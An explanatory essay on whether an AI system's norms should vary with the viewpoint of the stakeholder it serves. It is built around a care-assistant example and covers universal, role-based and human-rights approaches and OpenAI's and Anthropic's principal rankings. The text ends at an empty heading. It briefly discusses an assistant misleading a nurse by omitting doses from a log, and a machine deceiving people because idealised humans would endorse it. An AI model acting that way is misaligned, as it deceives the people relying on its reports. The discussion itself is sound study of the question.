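# Perspective-dependent value alignment: should the norms an AI follows vary with the stakeholder's viewpoint?

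## What it means for an AI's norms to depend on a viewpoint

Value alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. Much of this work involves only one machine and one human. But an AI system usually acts among several parties who disagree about what it should do, such as the person talking to it, the relative or business that installed it, bystanders, a regulator, and the company that built it. Perspective-dependent value alignment is the idea that the rules such a system follows should vary with the viewpoint it adopts. Opponents hold that the rules should stay the same whoever is asking. The dispute draws on computer science, moral philosophy and political theory, which use its key terms differently.

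"Value alignment" has no settled meaning. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, surveyed 172 papers and analysed 85 of them in full. Some authors use the term to mean that a human and a machine share an objective function, the formula whose score the machine tries to maximise. Others mean that the norms governing a system promote a given value. Others state a broad aim but say little about how to reach it, and some papers never define the term. The survey proposes that alignment is "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents", in which they express abstract values, put them into practice in differing contexts, and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. A single researcher did the coding and the search stopped at November 2023, so newer papers may define the term more consistently. A definition based on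 matching one human's objective cannot account for a second human who disagrees, whereas one based on the relation between norms and values requires specifying whose values are meant.

### A household with four demands

Suppose an elderly man lives at home with an AI care assistant, and the assistant sees him skip his heart tablets. He asks it to tell no one. His son, who pays for the service, wants to be told. The visiting nurse wants every missed dose logged. The company that makes the assistant wants it to send alerts only in emergencies.

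Some of these demands are compatible. The assistant could satisfy both the nurse and the maker, because a log entry is not an alert. On an ordinary day, it could also satisfy both the father and the maker by staying silent. It cannot satisfy both the father and the son, or both the father and the nurse. It can satisfy both the son and the maker only if a skipped tablet counts as an emergency.

McKinlay and colleagues describe a similar case. They suggest that a social-care robot may need to draw on very different values with a patient than with a care professional or a family member, and may have to switch in the time it takes to move between their rooms. They use this example to illustrate how fast context can change, and do not specify exactly what the robot would switch. It might change only its manner, or it might change the rule it follows about secrets, which would be far more serious.

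### Values, norms and the people who hold them

A *value* is a standard, such as safety or privacy, by which someone judges outcomes, actions and rules. McKinlay and colleagues separate values from goals, which people form out of their values in a particular situation, and from preferences, the priorities they set between options. The father values his independence, his goal this week is to avoid a fuss, and he prefers a silent assistant to a talkative one. He has stated only the preference, and it could just as well come from another value, since he may want to spare his son the worry. Most of the papers in the survey use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's account of values, in which some values inherently conflict, such as security and self-direction. The quarrel over the tablets closely fits that conflict.

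A *norm* is a rule that requires, permits or forbids an action in given conditions. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) represents a norm as a logical formula that specifies when an agent can or cannot perform an action and the state that results from it. The nurse's demand has this form. If a scheduled dose is not taken, the assistant must enter it in the log, and afterwards the log contains the entry.

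Researchers closer to social science want more than a formula. For Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, values are internal motivations, while norms are external, mutual expectations that a person may depart from if they can justify it. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who explains a social norm by what people expect others to do, what they believe others expect of them, and a preference for conforming that depends on those expectations. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a machine is aligned with a norm only if the norm connects in a structured way to practices that really are normative. Storing the norm's text in the system is not enough, because mere trends would then count as norms.

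These definitions disagree about whether the maker's rule on alerts is a norm. Under the formal definition, it is a norm as soon as an engineer writes it. Under the social definitions, it may not be one if nobody in the household has heard of it or expects anyone to follow it. The formal definition is more useful for stating the dispute because it lets us call all four demands norms without first deciding which of them has any authority.

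A *stakeholder* is a person or body that gives the AI instructions, is accountable for it, or is affected by what it does. McKinlay and colleagues found that the literature concentrates on developers and users. A designer with that focus would notice the maker and the father but could easily miss the son and the nurse. A *principal* is a stakeholder whose instructions the AI should give weight to. Ajmeri and colleagues use the same word for the human or organisation accountable for an artificial agent's actions. In this household the two meanings may refer to different parties, because the father gives instructions all day but the maker would have to answer for any harm to him.

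A *role* is a social position that brings duties and permissions. A nurse, for example, must record missed doses because her role requires it. She has that duty even if she thinks the log is pointless, and whoever replaces her will have it too.

A *perspective*, or viewpoint, belongs to a particular stakeholder and does not pass to a successor in that way. It consists of the stakeholder's values, their interpretation of those values, and the facts they have access to. Interpretation is listed separately because people can appeal to the same value and reach opposite conclusions. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory. One person defends it because jobs and prosperity are good for the community, while another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both argue from a concern for others. The father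 and son could likewise both appeal to care for the family.

The word "perspective" has many other uses. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, collected 227 papers from computational linguistics and neighbouring fields and identified 15 related concepts, ranging from values and ideology to sentiment and arguments. They also note a research programme called "perspectivism" that applies the term to the social, cultural and individual traits behind the labelling of language data, which is a different topic from an AI's norms.

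### Four things that can vary

Someone might say that what the assistant should do about the skipped tablets "depends on your point of view". This can mean at least four things, some of which are much stronger claims than others.

It may mean only that people have different **facts**. The father may know that the tablets make him dizzy and that his doctor has agreed to a lower dose. The nurse knows what skipping such tablets can do to a patient with his condition. The son knows neither. Each can reason well from what they know and still reach a different conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) calls it uncontroversial that people in one society may have evidence that people in another lack. Disagreements of this kind tend to shrink once people tell each other what they know, but the father's request for secrecy is an obstacle to that.

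Even if all four people knew every fact, the logging rule would still look better to some of them than to others. The nurse judges it by safety and approves, while the father judges it by privacy and disapproves. These are facts about each person's judgment, and all four could agree on them. The son can accept that the rule scores badly by his father's values without accepting that the assistant should break it. Researchers can even calculate how well a norm serves a value as one particular person understands it, and the result will vary with the person. The norm still applies to all of them. Ajmeri and colleagues list ways in which values and norms can be misaligned, including the case of a person whose values conflict with mandatory vaccination. That conflict would not exist if the norm stopped applying to everyone who disliked it. They treat it as a possible reason for the organisation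 to revise its norm or for the person to reflect on his values.

A much stronger claim is that the viewpoint determines **which norm binds the AI**. On this claim, the assistant ought to keep the secret when it takes the father's viewpoint and disclose it when it takes the son's, even though nothing else has changed. The assistant can hold two estimates of how good a rule looks, but it cannot both send the son a message and not send it. Anyone who makes this claim must therefore also say which viewpoint the assistant should take when it acts. Giving each person their own norm in their own conversation doesn't solve the problem. If the son calls and the assistant follows his norms, it reveals the father's secret, so following the father's norms an hour earlier served no purpose.

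Finally, the remark may mean that **moral claims are themselves true or false** only relative to somebody's standards, a view philosophers call metaethical moral relativism. Stojanovic, in *Relativism*, compares it with motion. The Eiffel Tower is at rest relative to a building across the river and in motion relative to the Sun, and there is no absolute fact about whether it is moving. In the same way, "telling the son would wrong his father" would be true by one set of standards and false by another, and no fact independent of all standards would settle the matter.

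One can accept the variation in facts and in how norms look while rejecting the claims about bindingness and truth. Suppose a family friend thinks that a competent adult may refuse his tablets in private, whether or not his relatives like it. She grants that the son knows less than the nurse, and that the logging rule looks intrusive to one man and sensible to another. But she denies that the assistant's duty changes when the son calls, and that "his confidence deserves respect" is true for the father and false for the son. She thinks the son is wrong. Her position is consistent. Heirs who quarrel over a will also know different things and hope for different outcomes, and nobody infers that the house belongs to each of them from his own point of view.

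Someone can also accept either of the claims about bindingness and truth without the other. They can hold that the assistant has one duty when it acts for the father and another when it acts for the nurse, and think it is true for everybody that duties vary in this way. Opposing lawyers have different duties, for example, and this doesn't imply relativism. Conversely, a relativist about moral truth might still want the assistant to apply one fixed rule to the whole household, because people need to know what to expect of it.

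### One principle, different instructions

Different behavior on different occasions is poor evidence that an AI's norms depend on a viewpoint. Suppose the maker builds a household assistant to follow one principle, that it should keep a competent adult's confidences unless silence puts a life in immediate danger. On Monday the father skips a tablet and the assistant says nothing. On Thursday he collapses, and it calls an ambulance and tells the crew about the tablets. Anyone who applied the principle to Thursday's facts, including the father, would reach the same result. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, reports a similar argument about societies, whose moral beliefs may differ because they have to implement the same values under different conditions. He also gives the relativist's reply that different conditions cannot explain many other disagreements, such as the one over eating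 animals. Similarly, the father and his son may still disagree after they agree on every circumstance.

We can tell the two kinds of variation apart by holding the situation fixed, including what everyone in it wants, and changing only whose viewpoint the assistant takes. If the instruction changes, the norm is perspective-dependent. "Do what the patient wishes about his own medicine" mentions a viewpoint, but it gives the same instruction whether the assistant is dealing with the father, the son or the nurse. The instruction given by "Do what the person now addressing you wishes" changes when the son picks up the telephone. One could write any perspective-dependent scheme as a single universal principle, so counting principles doesn't show whether a norm depends on viewpoint.

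Philosophers also use "perspectivism" for the thesis that what an agent ought to do depends on the agent's limited evidence rather than on all the facts. Kiesewetter (2011) defends this thesis against objectivists in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*. That debate concerns one agent's ignorance, not a conflict between several people's norms, so perspectivists and objectivists can each hold any view on whose norms an AI should follow.

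### Four positions

The main positions differ on which norm binds the AI. All of them are compatible with people knowing different things and rating rules differently, and none requires moral truth to be relative.

Some favour one set of norms for everyone, so that the assistant applies the same rules to father, son, nurse and maker. McKinlay and colleagues lend this view some support when they say that an agent with clear, well-defined values built in is a safer design than one whose only value is to satisfy its stakeholders. Others think the norms should depend on the AI's role, so that a home-care assistant takes on the duties of that position much as the nurse takes on hers, whatever the people around it value. A third group would have the norms follow the community or setting in which the AI acts, so that an assistant in one culture might rightly keep a secret that an identical machine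 elsewhere would pass on. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* calls this the appropriateness framework. A fourth view is that an AI should follow norms that every affected party could accept despite their differing values. In this household, that would mean finding a rule about missed doses that father, son, nurse and maker could each accept without first agreeing on how much privacy is worth.

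## The case for one set of norms for everyone

On this view, the assistant should apply the same rule about missed doses regardless of who is speaking to it, who pays for it or who built it. Defenders of this view have four main arguments, and a reader who rejects one may still accept the others.

### Impartiality

The philosopher Thomas Nagel set out the idea behind the first argument in his 1979 lectures, published as *The Limits of Objectivity* in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. We all start from a point of view in which our own pain and plans matter most. Nagel thinks we can also step back, see ourselves as one person among others, and ask which of our reasons still hold. His example is a hospital ward after a fire. A burned man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but he can't see why the groans from the next bed give him any reason to want his neighbour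 to have one. Nagel calls this question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful and that gives the man a reason to want it relieved.

Nagel also proposes a condition of generality, under which a reason for one person to act applies, in some general form, to anyone else in comparable circumstances. Suppose the father's wish for privacy gives the assistant a reason to keep quiet while he is talking to it. The general form might be that a competent adult's wish for privacy about his own medicine counts in favour of silence, whoever is on the line. When the son telephones an hour later, neither the father's wish nor the medical risk has changed. To answer differently, the assistant would have to treat the change of speaker as relevant in itself, and defenders of impartiality see no ground for that.

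This last step is the doubtful one, and Nagel's lectures do not establish it. He distinguishes agent-neutral reasons, such as the reason to reduce suffering, which are reasons for anyone, from agent-relative reasons, such as the reason to pursue one's own interest, which refer to the person who has them. He counts both as objective, because an outsider can understand both. "Look after the person you are acting for" could therefore pass his test, yet it would lead an assistant acting for the son and one acting for the father to act differently. He adds that the condition of generality may be false, or true only of some reasons, and he warns against assuming that all real reasons are agent-neutral. Korsgaard, replying to him, argues that values are neither subjective nor objective but intersubjective, and that they depend on the structure of personal relations. If so, the fact that the father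 confided in this particular assistant could matter in a way that cannot be seen from the impersonal standpoint.

The argument for one set of norms is strongest for pain and danger to life, which give everyone a reason to care. It is much weaker for secrets, because their importance depends partly on who confided in whom.

### Protecting the person with the least say

If a norm depends on a viewpoint, somebody has to choose the viewpoint. Usually the people who install, configure and pay for the system will choose it, along with whoever is giving it instructions. People who are affected by the system but never instruct it have no influence over the choice. Over many decisions, norms that vary with the viewpoint will therefore tend to favour those who give the instructions, and the weaker party will lose more often. A norm that stays the same no matter who instructs the system removes that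 advantage.

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* that research on algorithmic fairness draws heavily on American legal concepts. It rarely deals with discrimination by religion or language, although human rights doctrine gives these the same standing as race and gender. A country's laws may also leave some groups without adequate protection. An AI system that took its norms entirely from local law would reproduce that gap, whereas a universal standard gives people something to check the law against.

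This argument rests on how power usually works, and nobody has yet measured the drift in deployed assistants. In the household, the drift could go either way, because an assistant that defers to whoever speaks to it will mostly defer to the father, who is frailer, while one that defers to the account holder will favour the son.

Applying one norm to everyone protects the weaker party only if the norm's content protects them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that universal framings of human values obscure the question of which values a system should capture, and that companies advertise their work as benefiting humanity without acknowledging how much people differ. A maker who writes one rule for every household may just be writing down its own viewpoint. Prabhakaran and colleagues share this worry, which they call value imposition, and want developers to state their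 values openly so others can contest them.

### Predictability and accountability

A popular assistant may hold millions of conversations, and most of the people it affects will see only their own. When the assistant's log shows no missed doses, the nurse needs to know whether the father took all his tablets or asked the assistant to leave something out. If what the assistant records depends on whose viewpoint it adopted that day, she can't rely on the log even when it is complete.

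Norms that vary with viewpoint also make accountability difficult. To decide whether the assistant did wrong, a court or regulator has to compare its conduct with a norm. If the assistant told the son about the tablets, its maker could reply that it had taken the son's viewpoint, and if it kept quiet, the maker could point to the father's. Nobody could then show that the assistant had broken its norm. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) propose an adjudication system that would give a single authoritative answer on whether any behaviour is permitted, with national law holding manufacturers and operators to that answer. They favour unified decision-making partly because it would make the environment predictable for AI producers.

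However, the argument doesn't quite show that everyone needs the same norms. "Do what the person now addressing you wishes" is a perspective-dependent rule, but anyone who has read it can predict what the assistant will do, and a court can check whether the assistant complied. Under this rule, the nurse would know in advance that the log is worthless. The argument rules out a scheme that lets the system or its maker pick the viewpoint afterwards. Published rules can prevent that without being the same for everyone, and some defenders of role-based norms favour published rules that no user can waive. Uniformity also has a drawback, since a mistaken rule goes wrong in every household at once.

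### One principle applied to different facts

The remaining argument is that much of the variation people point to is only apparent. One principle can require silence on an ordinary day and disclosure in an emergency, as it did when the father collapsed. Similarly, an international covenant of 1966 recognises everyone's right to the "highest attainable standard" of health, and Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that its requirements will vary with time and place. A very poor country can satisfy it with a fairly low standard of treatment, and if AI makes care cheaper, the required standard rises. Officials in a rich country and a poor one would be applying the same norm, though an observer might conclude that their norms differed.

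Nagel has a reply to some of the disagreement that remains. He is surprised that so many people conclude from moral disagreement between cultures that there are no objective values. He argues that people learn morality under social pressure and often have a strong interest in the answers, so we should expect wide disagreement even if correct answers exist. He compares this to the resistance to the heliocentric theory and the theory of evolution. His argument removes one reason to doubt that universal norms exist, but it does not identify any.

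Anyone can rewrite a viewpoint-dependent scheme as a single principle, so a universalist also has to specify which facts may change the verdict. Medical risk and mental competence are obvious candidates, but the speaker's identity can't count. If people agree on the permitted facts and still disagree about the verdict, the universalist needs a substantive shared norm.

### Human rights as the shared content

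Prabhakaran and colleagues propose taking that content from human rights, with the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as their main example. They argue that these rights are no longer merely Western. The declaration's drafting committee included representatives from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and scholars have found some support for human rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions. Anti-colonial movements have invoked them to resist outside interference. They concede that Western states have sometimes used human rights strategically, and that the language of rights may not capture every collective good. They claim that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient.

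Bajgar and Horenovsky want a narrower list, limited to negative rights, which protect a person from interference. It leaves out positive rights, which entitle a person to be given something. They argue that states are the natural providers of pensions and health care, and that it would make no sense to oblige every AI system to supply them. They also think countries disagree less about negative rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) classes Articles 3 to 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as mainly negative and Articles 22 to 27 as mainly positive, so by that division the restriction keeps the larger part of the Declaration.

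They count a behaviour as compliant with human rights if a particular adjudication system would judge it so. An AI system would learn to predict such judgments from sources such as case law and human feedback, and discard plans that carry too much risk. It would still pursue its owner's goals, but only within these limits.

To keep an owner's goals from overriding the limits, the penalty for violating a right must be large relative to the reward from the owner's task. Let R be the largest reward the system can earn from the task, and let P be the penalty. A plan that violates the right with probability q is worth at most R − qP. If doing nothing is worth zero, the plan stops being worthwhile once q exceeds R/P. Keeping the risk below one in a thousand therefore requires a penalty a thousand times R. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the penalty as R divided by p, and describe p as the probability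 with which the system should *respect* the right. This looks like a slip, because with p at 0.999 the penalty would barely exceed R, and a plan with an even chance of violating the right could still be worthwhile. The formula works if p is the tolerated probability of *violation*. It also requires R to have an upper limit, because unlimited reward could outweigh any fixed penalty. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that the reward for some tasks may have no natural limit.

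The harder problem is that rights conflict. Only a few, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute in law. Courts must weigh most of the others against each other, and Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that nobody can say in advance whether free speech or privacy will take priority. They quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy's observation that charters use abstract language to promote agreement and leave disagreements over substance for later. They would also give national and regional bodies some room to reflect cultural differences. The same convention could then permit an act in one region and forbid it in another, which is a partial concession to those who think norms should follow the community. They add that a cautious system could avoid any behaviour that any of these bodies might condemn.

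Writing the rights down doesn't ensure that a system will respect them either. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested four language models on the Declaration. Their responses rarely violated it outright, but some used differences between groups of people to justify unequal treatment, for instance in medical prioritisation. The clearest misalignment was on Articles 4 and 5, which prohibit slavery and torture. These articles allow no exceptions, so any exception a model grants is plainly an error. The result may therefore reflect how easy such errors are to identify as much as how often models make them.

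### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distrusts lists of principles. He asks what goal people should give a future machine powerful enough to reshape the world. His answer starts from the difference between a person's *decision* and their *volition*, which is what they would choose if they knew the facts. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his decision is A and his volition is B. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to humanity. He proposes that the machine estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together", and that it act where those wishes agree.

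Three quantities limit its conclusions. *Spread* is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, *muddle* is how inconsistent it is, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

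Coherent extrapolated volition is a universal proposal because it gives no one's present viewpoint priority. Yudkowsky defends it by appealing to impartiality. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers asking what they would advise an atheist American who was building the same machine, and then following that advice themselves. Advice to install one's own creed fails, because the American would follow it and install his.

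The two proposals differ in how they protect minorities. Yudkowsky refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting design, saying he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He accepts that 80% of extrapolated humanity might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who could see the predicted outcome and veto it. A charter can protect the weak but may entrench its drafters' mistakes, while extrapolation can correct those mistakes but may leave the weak dependent on the majority. Anyone who favours universal norms mainly to protect the weaker party therefore has good reason to prefer the charter.

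It is also uncertain whether extrapolated wishes would converge. Yudkowsky expects some convergence, because many disagreements rest on factual errors, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also suggests, by analogy and without evidence, that hatreds between groups cancel out while goodwill adds up. More recently, *Societal and technological progress* objects that this view assumes something "true and deep" is waiting for people to discover it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) does not find the framing very useful, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky does allow that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the machine should stop rather than force an answer. But a method that may return nothing is a poor source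 of norms for a system that has to act today.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that the standard of correctness is still only what humanity would want. If the machine concluded that idealised humans would endorse a well-meant deception, it would deceive. The paper defends a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. Beyond that minimum, it leaves room for different values. This argument is stronger for accuracy than for honesty, because a lie told on someone's behalf often does serve that person's goals.

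### A floor for the worst cases

Defenders of universal norms can answer both the conflict of rights and the failure of convergence by proposing a minimal set of norms, which requires agreement only on the worst cases. Bajgar and Horenovsky observe that practically every country protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent. People can support these protections for their own religious, ethical or political reasons, forming what philosophers call an overlapping consensus. Yudkowsky likewise holds that it takes less agreement to rule something out than to steer humanity towards a particular future, though he came to doubt that such rules belonged in the starting design.

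This reply is good but limited. People who disagree about confidentiality can still agree that an assistant must not poison its patient. But the floor attracts agreement because it covers few of the questions an assistant faces on an ordinary day, and each addition brings back the disputes it avoided. Bajgar and Horenovsky recognise the limits, warning that a world could respect every negative right and still fall far short of what AI could offer.

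### Applying one norm to the skipped tablets

Universal norms settle several questions in the household example. Paying doesn't entitle the son to a different rule. The assistant can't promise the father secrecy and then tell the son just because the son asks. If it has to meet a minimum standard of honesty, it can't tell the son that his father took the tablets when he didn't, although it may be able to decline to answer. It also calls for help if the father collapses.

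The proposals give much less guidance on an ordinary missed dose. Negative rights seem to favour the father. Telling the son interferes with the father's privacy, while keeping quiet about a dose he chose to skip does not obviously interfere with anything. But courts balance privacy against other rights, and the nurse's log may be a reasonable limit on it, especially if the father agreed to the log when he accepted care. Bajgar and Horenovsky advise a system in doubt to choose a clearly permissible option or ask a human, but here the humans to ask are the four people who disagree.

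Extrapolation might do better if the father is skipping the tablets because they make him dizzy, since he might want the nurse to know once he understood that she could help to change the dose. If she explains this and he still refuses, his informed refusal settles the matter under Yudkowsky's rule for dealings between humans, which Yudkowsky expressly does not extend to powerful machines. The rule also covers only what counts as helping the father, not what the assistant owes the nurse, who is responsible for his care and may be relying on the log.

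An assistant could apply either "keep a competent adult's confidences unless his life is in immediate danger" or "record every missed dose for the nurse" in every household, whoever was speaking. Both rules are compatible with impartiality, predictability and a minimum set of basic rights. Choosing between them means deciding how much weight to give privacy against safety, which was the original disagreement between the father and the nurse.

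## The case for norms fixed by the AI's role

Defenders of role-based norms think an AI that finds the father's tablets untouched should decide whether to report it by asking what its role in the household requires. On this view, it should neither carry out one person's preferences nor try to do what is best for humanity as a whole. A nurse who found the tablets would log the missed dose without weighing privacy against safety from scratch, while a neighbour who noticed them could keep quiet without doing anything wrong.

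### Why preferences are not enough

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this case at length in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue against a set of assumptions they call preferentism. Preferentists hold that preferences adequately represent what people value and that rational agents maximise the satisfaction of their preferences. They therefore conclude that an AI should maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences, or of the combined preferences of everybody it serves.

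Suppose the father once wanted reminders and now wants none. If he changed his mind because he learned that the tablets make him dizzy, the assistant can follow the better-informed preference. But he may have just got used to managing alone, and people's preferences also adapt to bad circumstances, including oppressive ones. The later preference is then no better informed than the earlier one, and the assistant needs a standard beyond the two preferences to choose between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose taking that standard from the task or role.

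Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI companies already train models to follow norms for their role, though researchers usually describe this as learning human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate higher. The raters judge things such as how well a response follows its instructions, or whether it is harmful. A rater who enjoys rude jokes can still mark one down as a poor reply to a customer, just as someone can judge a knife to be a good knife without wanting it. This is a fair account of what companies ask raters to do, but it doesn't show that raters keep their own tastes out of their ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that judgments collected in one context are unlikely to generalise to others.

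They think a single score is good enough for a narrow system that buys groceries or plans a trip, because people know roughly how they trade cost against quality. A general-purpose assistant needs an ideal of good assistance. It would not presume to know what the father wants, and where a choice is hard it would inform him without trying to optimise his life. It would give his lasting values some priority over his immediate request. It would also respect other people's values, and might refuse to help him harm someone.

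The last requirement gives the son and the nurse some standing but does not specify how much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that assisting one person is a relatively clear idea, while assisting several people with conflicting values is far less obvious. Their contractualist answer is that the affected parties should negotiate the norms for each kind of system. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and household assistants would follow rules written for household assistants. This also makes the engineering easier, since a system has to learn only a limited set of constraints, not most of people's preferences.

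### What a role can justify

Philosophers have argued for decades about where the duties of a role come from. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises Michael Hardimon's account. In this account, people do not freely choose role obligations one by one, but the obligations depend at least partly on their accepting the role. The obligations bind whoever holds the position partly because of the good the institution does.

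This account is an awkward fit for an AI because it is unclear whether a machine can accept a position. Two approaches avoid the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assign a role to the AI itself and ask what a good assistant would do. Baum and colleagues start from the roles of the human who deploys and supervises the system. Their example is an AI secretary that answers mail for a woman who leads a research group. She owes mentorship to her students and confidentiality to her institution, and the secretary should act on those commitments. The two approaches can give different answers in the household. An assistant working under the nurse's supervision would inherit her duty to log, but one with its own role might not have that duty.

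Even a human role cannot excuse everything. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum examined the claim that a lawyer who leads a jury to a false belief is advocating, not deceiving. He answered that calling the act advocacy does not stop it from being deception. Similarly, if the assistant leaves a skipped dose out of a log that the nurse takes to be complete, it has misled the nurse, even if its maker calls the omission discretion. Baum and colleagues draw a lesson from Applbaum that is more favorable to roles, which is that role-based reasons are not absolute but also do not reduce to the role-holder's personal morality. The two readings are compatible, because a role may add reasons for an act without removing the reasons against it.

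David Luban's *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) offers a way to check whether a role justifies an act. The lawyer justifies the act by a duty of the role, the duty by what the role needs, the role by the institution it belongs to, and the institution by the good it does. The excuse is only as strong as these justifications. The assistant's silence might pass this test. It keeps quiet because it owes the father confidentiality, it owes him that because he would otherwise switch it off, and assistants of this kind let frail people go on living at home. If the maker instead allows alerts only in emergencies because alerts cost money to handle, the rule is part of the assistant's role on paper but does not serve the purpose that justifies the role.

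### Whether outcomes look different from different positions

Suppose the father's assistant could prevent two other assistants from betraying confidences by telling the son what the father said in confidence. If broken confidences are bad and one ought to bring about the best outcome, it should tell the son. Many people would say that it still should not, perhaps because they think the duty of confidence does not depend on outcomes.

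Amartya Sen offered a different explanation in *Rights and Agency* (1982). He kept the idea that consequences matter, but allowed the value of a state of affairs to depend on the position of the person evaluating it. A world in which I have betrayed someone may be worse from my position than from a bystander's. This view, called *evaluator relativity*, doesn't make value a matter of opinion, because anyone in my position should evaluate the betrayal the same way. It would allow the father's AI assistant to rate disclosure as worse than the nurse's record-keeping system does, without either being mistaken.

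Donald Regan's reply, *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983), opposed relativising goodness in this way. Doing so creates a problem when the two systems have to cooperate. If one reports that silence would be better and the other that logging would be, they appear to disagree. On Sen's view both can be right, each from its own position, so they share no standard of a good result to work towards. The people in the household would also lose a way of criticising either system, because anyone who said "this turned out badly" could always be asked from whose position it was bad.

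Role-based norms can be justified without Sen's theory. Nagel's agent-relative reasons are enough, because everyone can agree that an agent has a duty to keep the confidences people place in it. Baum and colleagues use a similar idea to solve a different problem. They want an AI to respond to the reasons of the particular human who controls it, but if a reason applies to everybody, responding to it doesn't show who controls the AI. They propose that such a reason enters the system's instructions through somebody's role. Confidentiality may matter to all rational people, but an AI secretary observes it because its supervisor belongs to an institution that requires it. This account specifies who owes what to whom and leaves open whether goodness itself varies with position.

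### How two companies rank the parties

Two AI companies have published role norms for their own systems: OpenAI in its Model Spec, and Anthropic in a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI announced the latest revision of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision organises the guidance around five values, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products on its models direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old.

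OpenAI (2025) described the ranking a year earlier, in the October 2025 version. Every instruction has a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones.

- *Root* rules come only from OpenAI, and no message can override them. They mostly prohibit things, such as contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm.
- *System* rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by characteristics of the user, such as age.
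- *Developer* and *user* instructions follow in that order.
- *Guidelines* are defaults that context alone can displace. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing.

Text that the model reads during a task, such as a web page or a quoted letter, has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* distinguishes defaults that users can change from boundaries that they can't. A user who asks to be roasted should generally get the roast despite a default against abuse, but a hard boundary rules out helping a user with a bomb. OpenAI also treats benefiting humanity as its own goal, and does not want models to pursue it autonomously. This norm is tied to the model's role, much as a hospital exists to improve health but doesn't want each porter acting on his own theory of public health.

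OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, reasoning that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive in an open market. Users keep whatever protections the root and system rules give them. In its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI commits to further principles, including easy access to safety-critical information and openness about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It encourages outside developers to follow these principles but does not require them to. A father who talks to ChatGPT therefore has some assurances that he may lack with another company's care assistant built on the same model.

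The latest revision gives more weight to people outside the conversation. Under the value that OpenAI calls care, a model should attend to the circumstances of those affected and follow relevant social and professional norms, as Newsroom America reports. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports two other changes. Users and developers may explicitly ask the model to adopt a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that someone wants to hear it. Controlling side effects is also now a user-level principle, so under the 2025 scheme a user or developer can explicitly override it. The document describes intended conduct, and OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

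Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses that deploy Claude) and users. Claude should trust them roughly in that order, though the order is not a strict hierarchy. Anthropic asks Claude to treat an operator much as a new employee would treat a reasonably trusted employer, following sensible instructions without demanding reasons but becoming more sceptical as the potential harm grows. Operators may restrict what Claude does, change its defaults, and give users more or less freedom.

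Operators may not turn Claude against the users it is serving. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services when life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it should not help the operator collect users' data illegally. People who are not principals have no authority to instruct Claude, but Claude should still be honest and considerate towards them. When the document leaves a case open, Claude should ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. This is very close to the ideal that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe.

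### The four demands under each ranking

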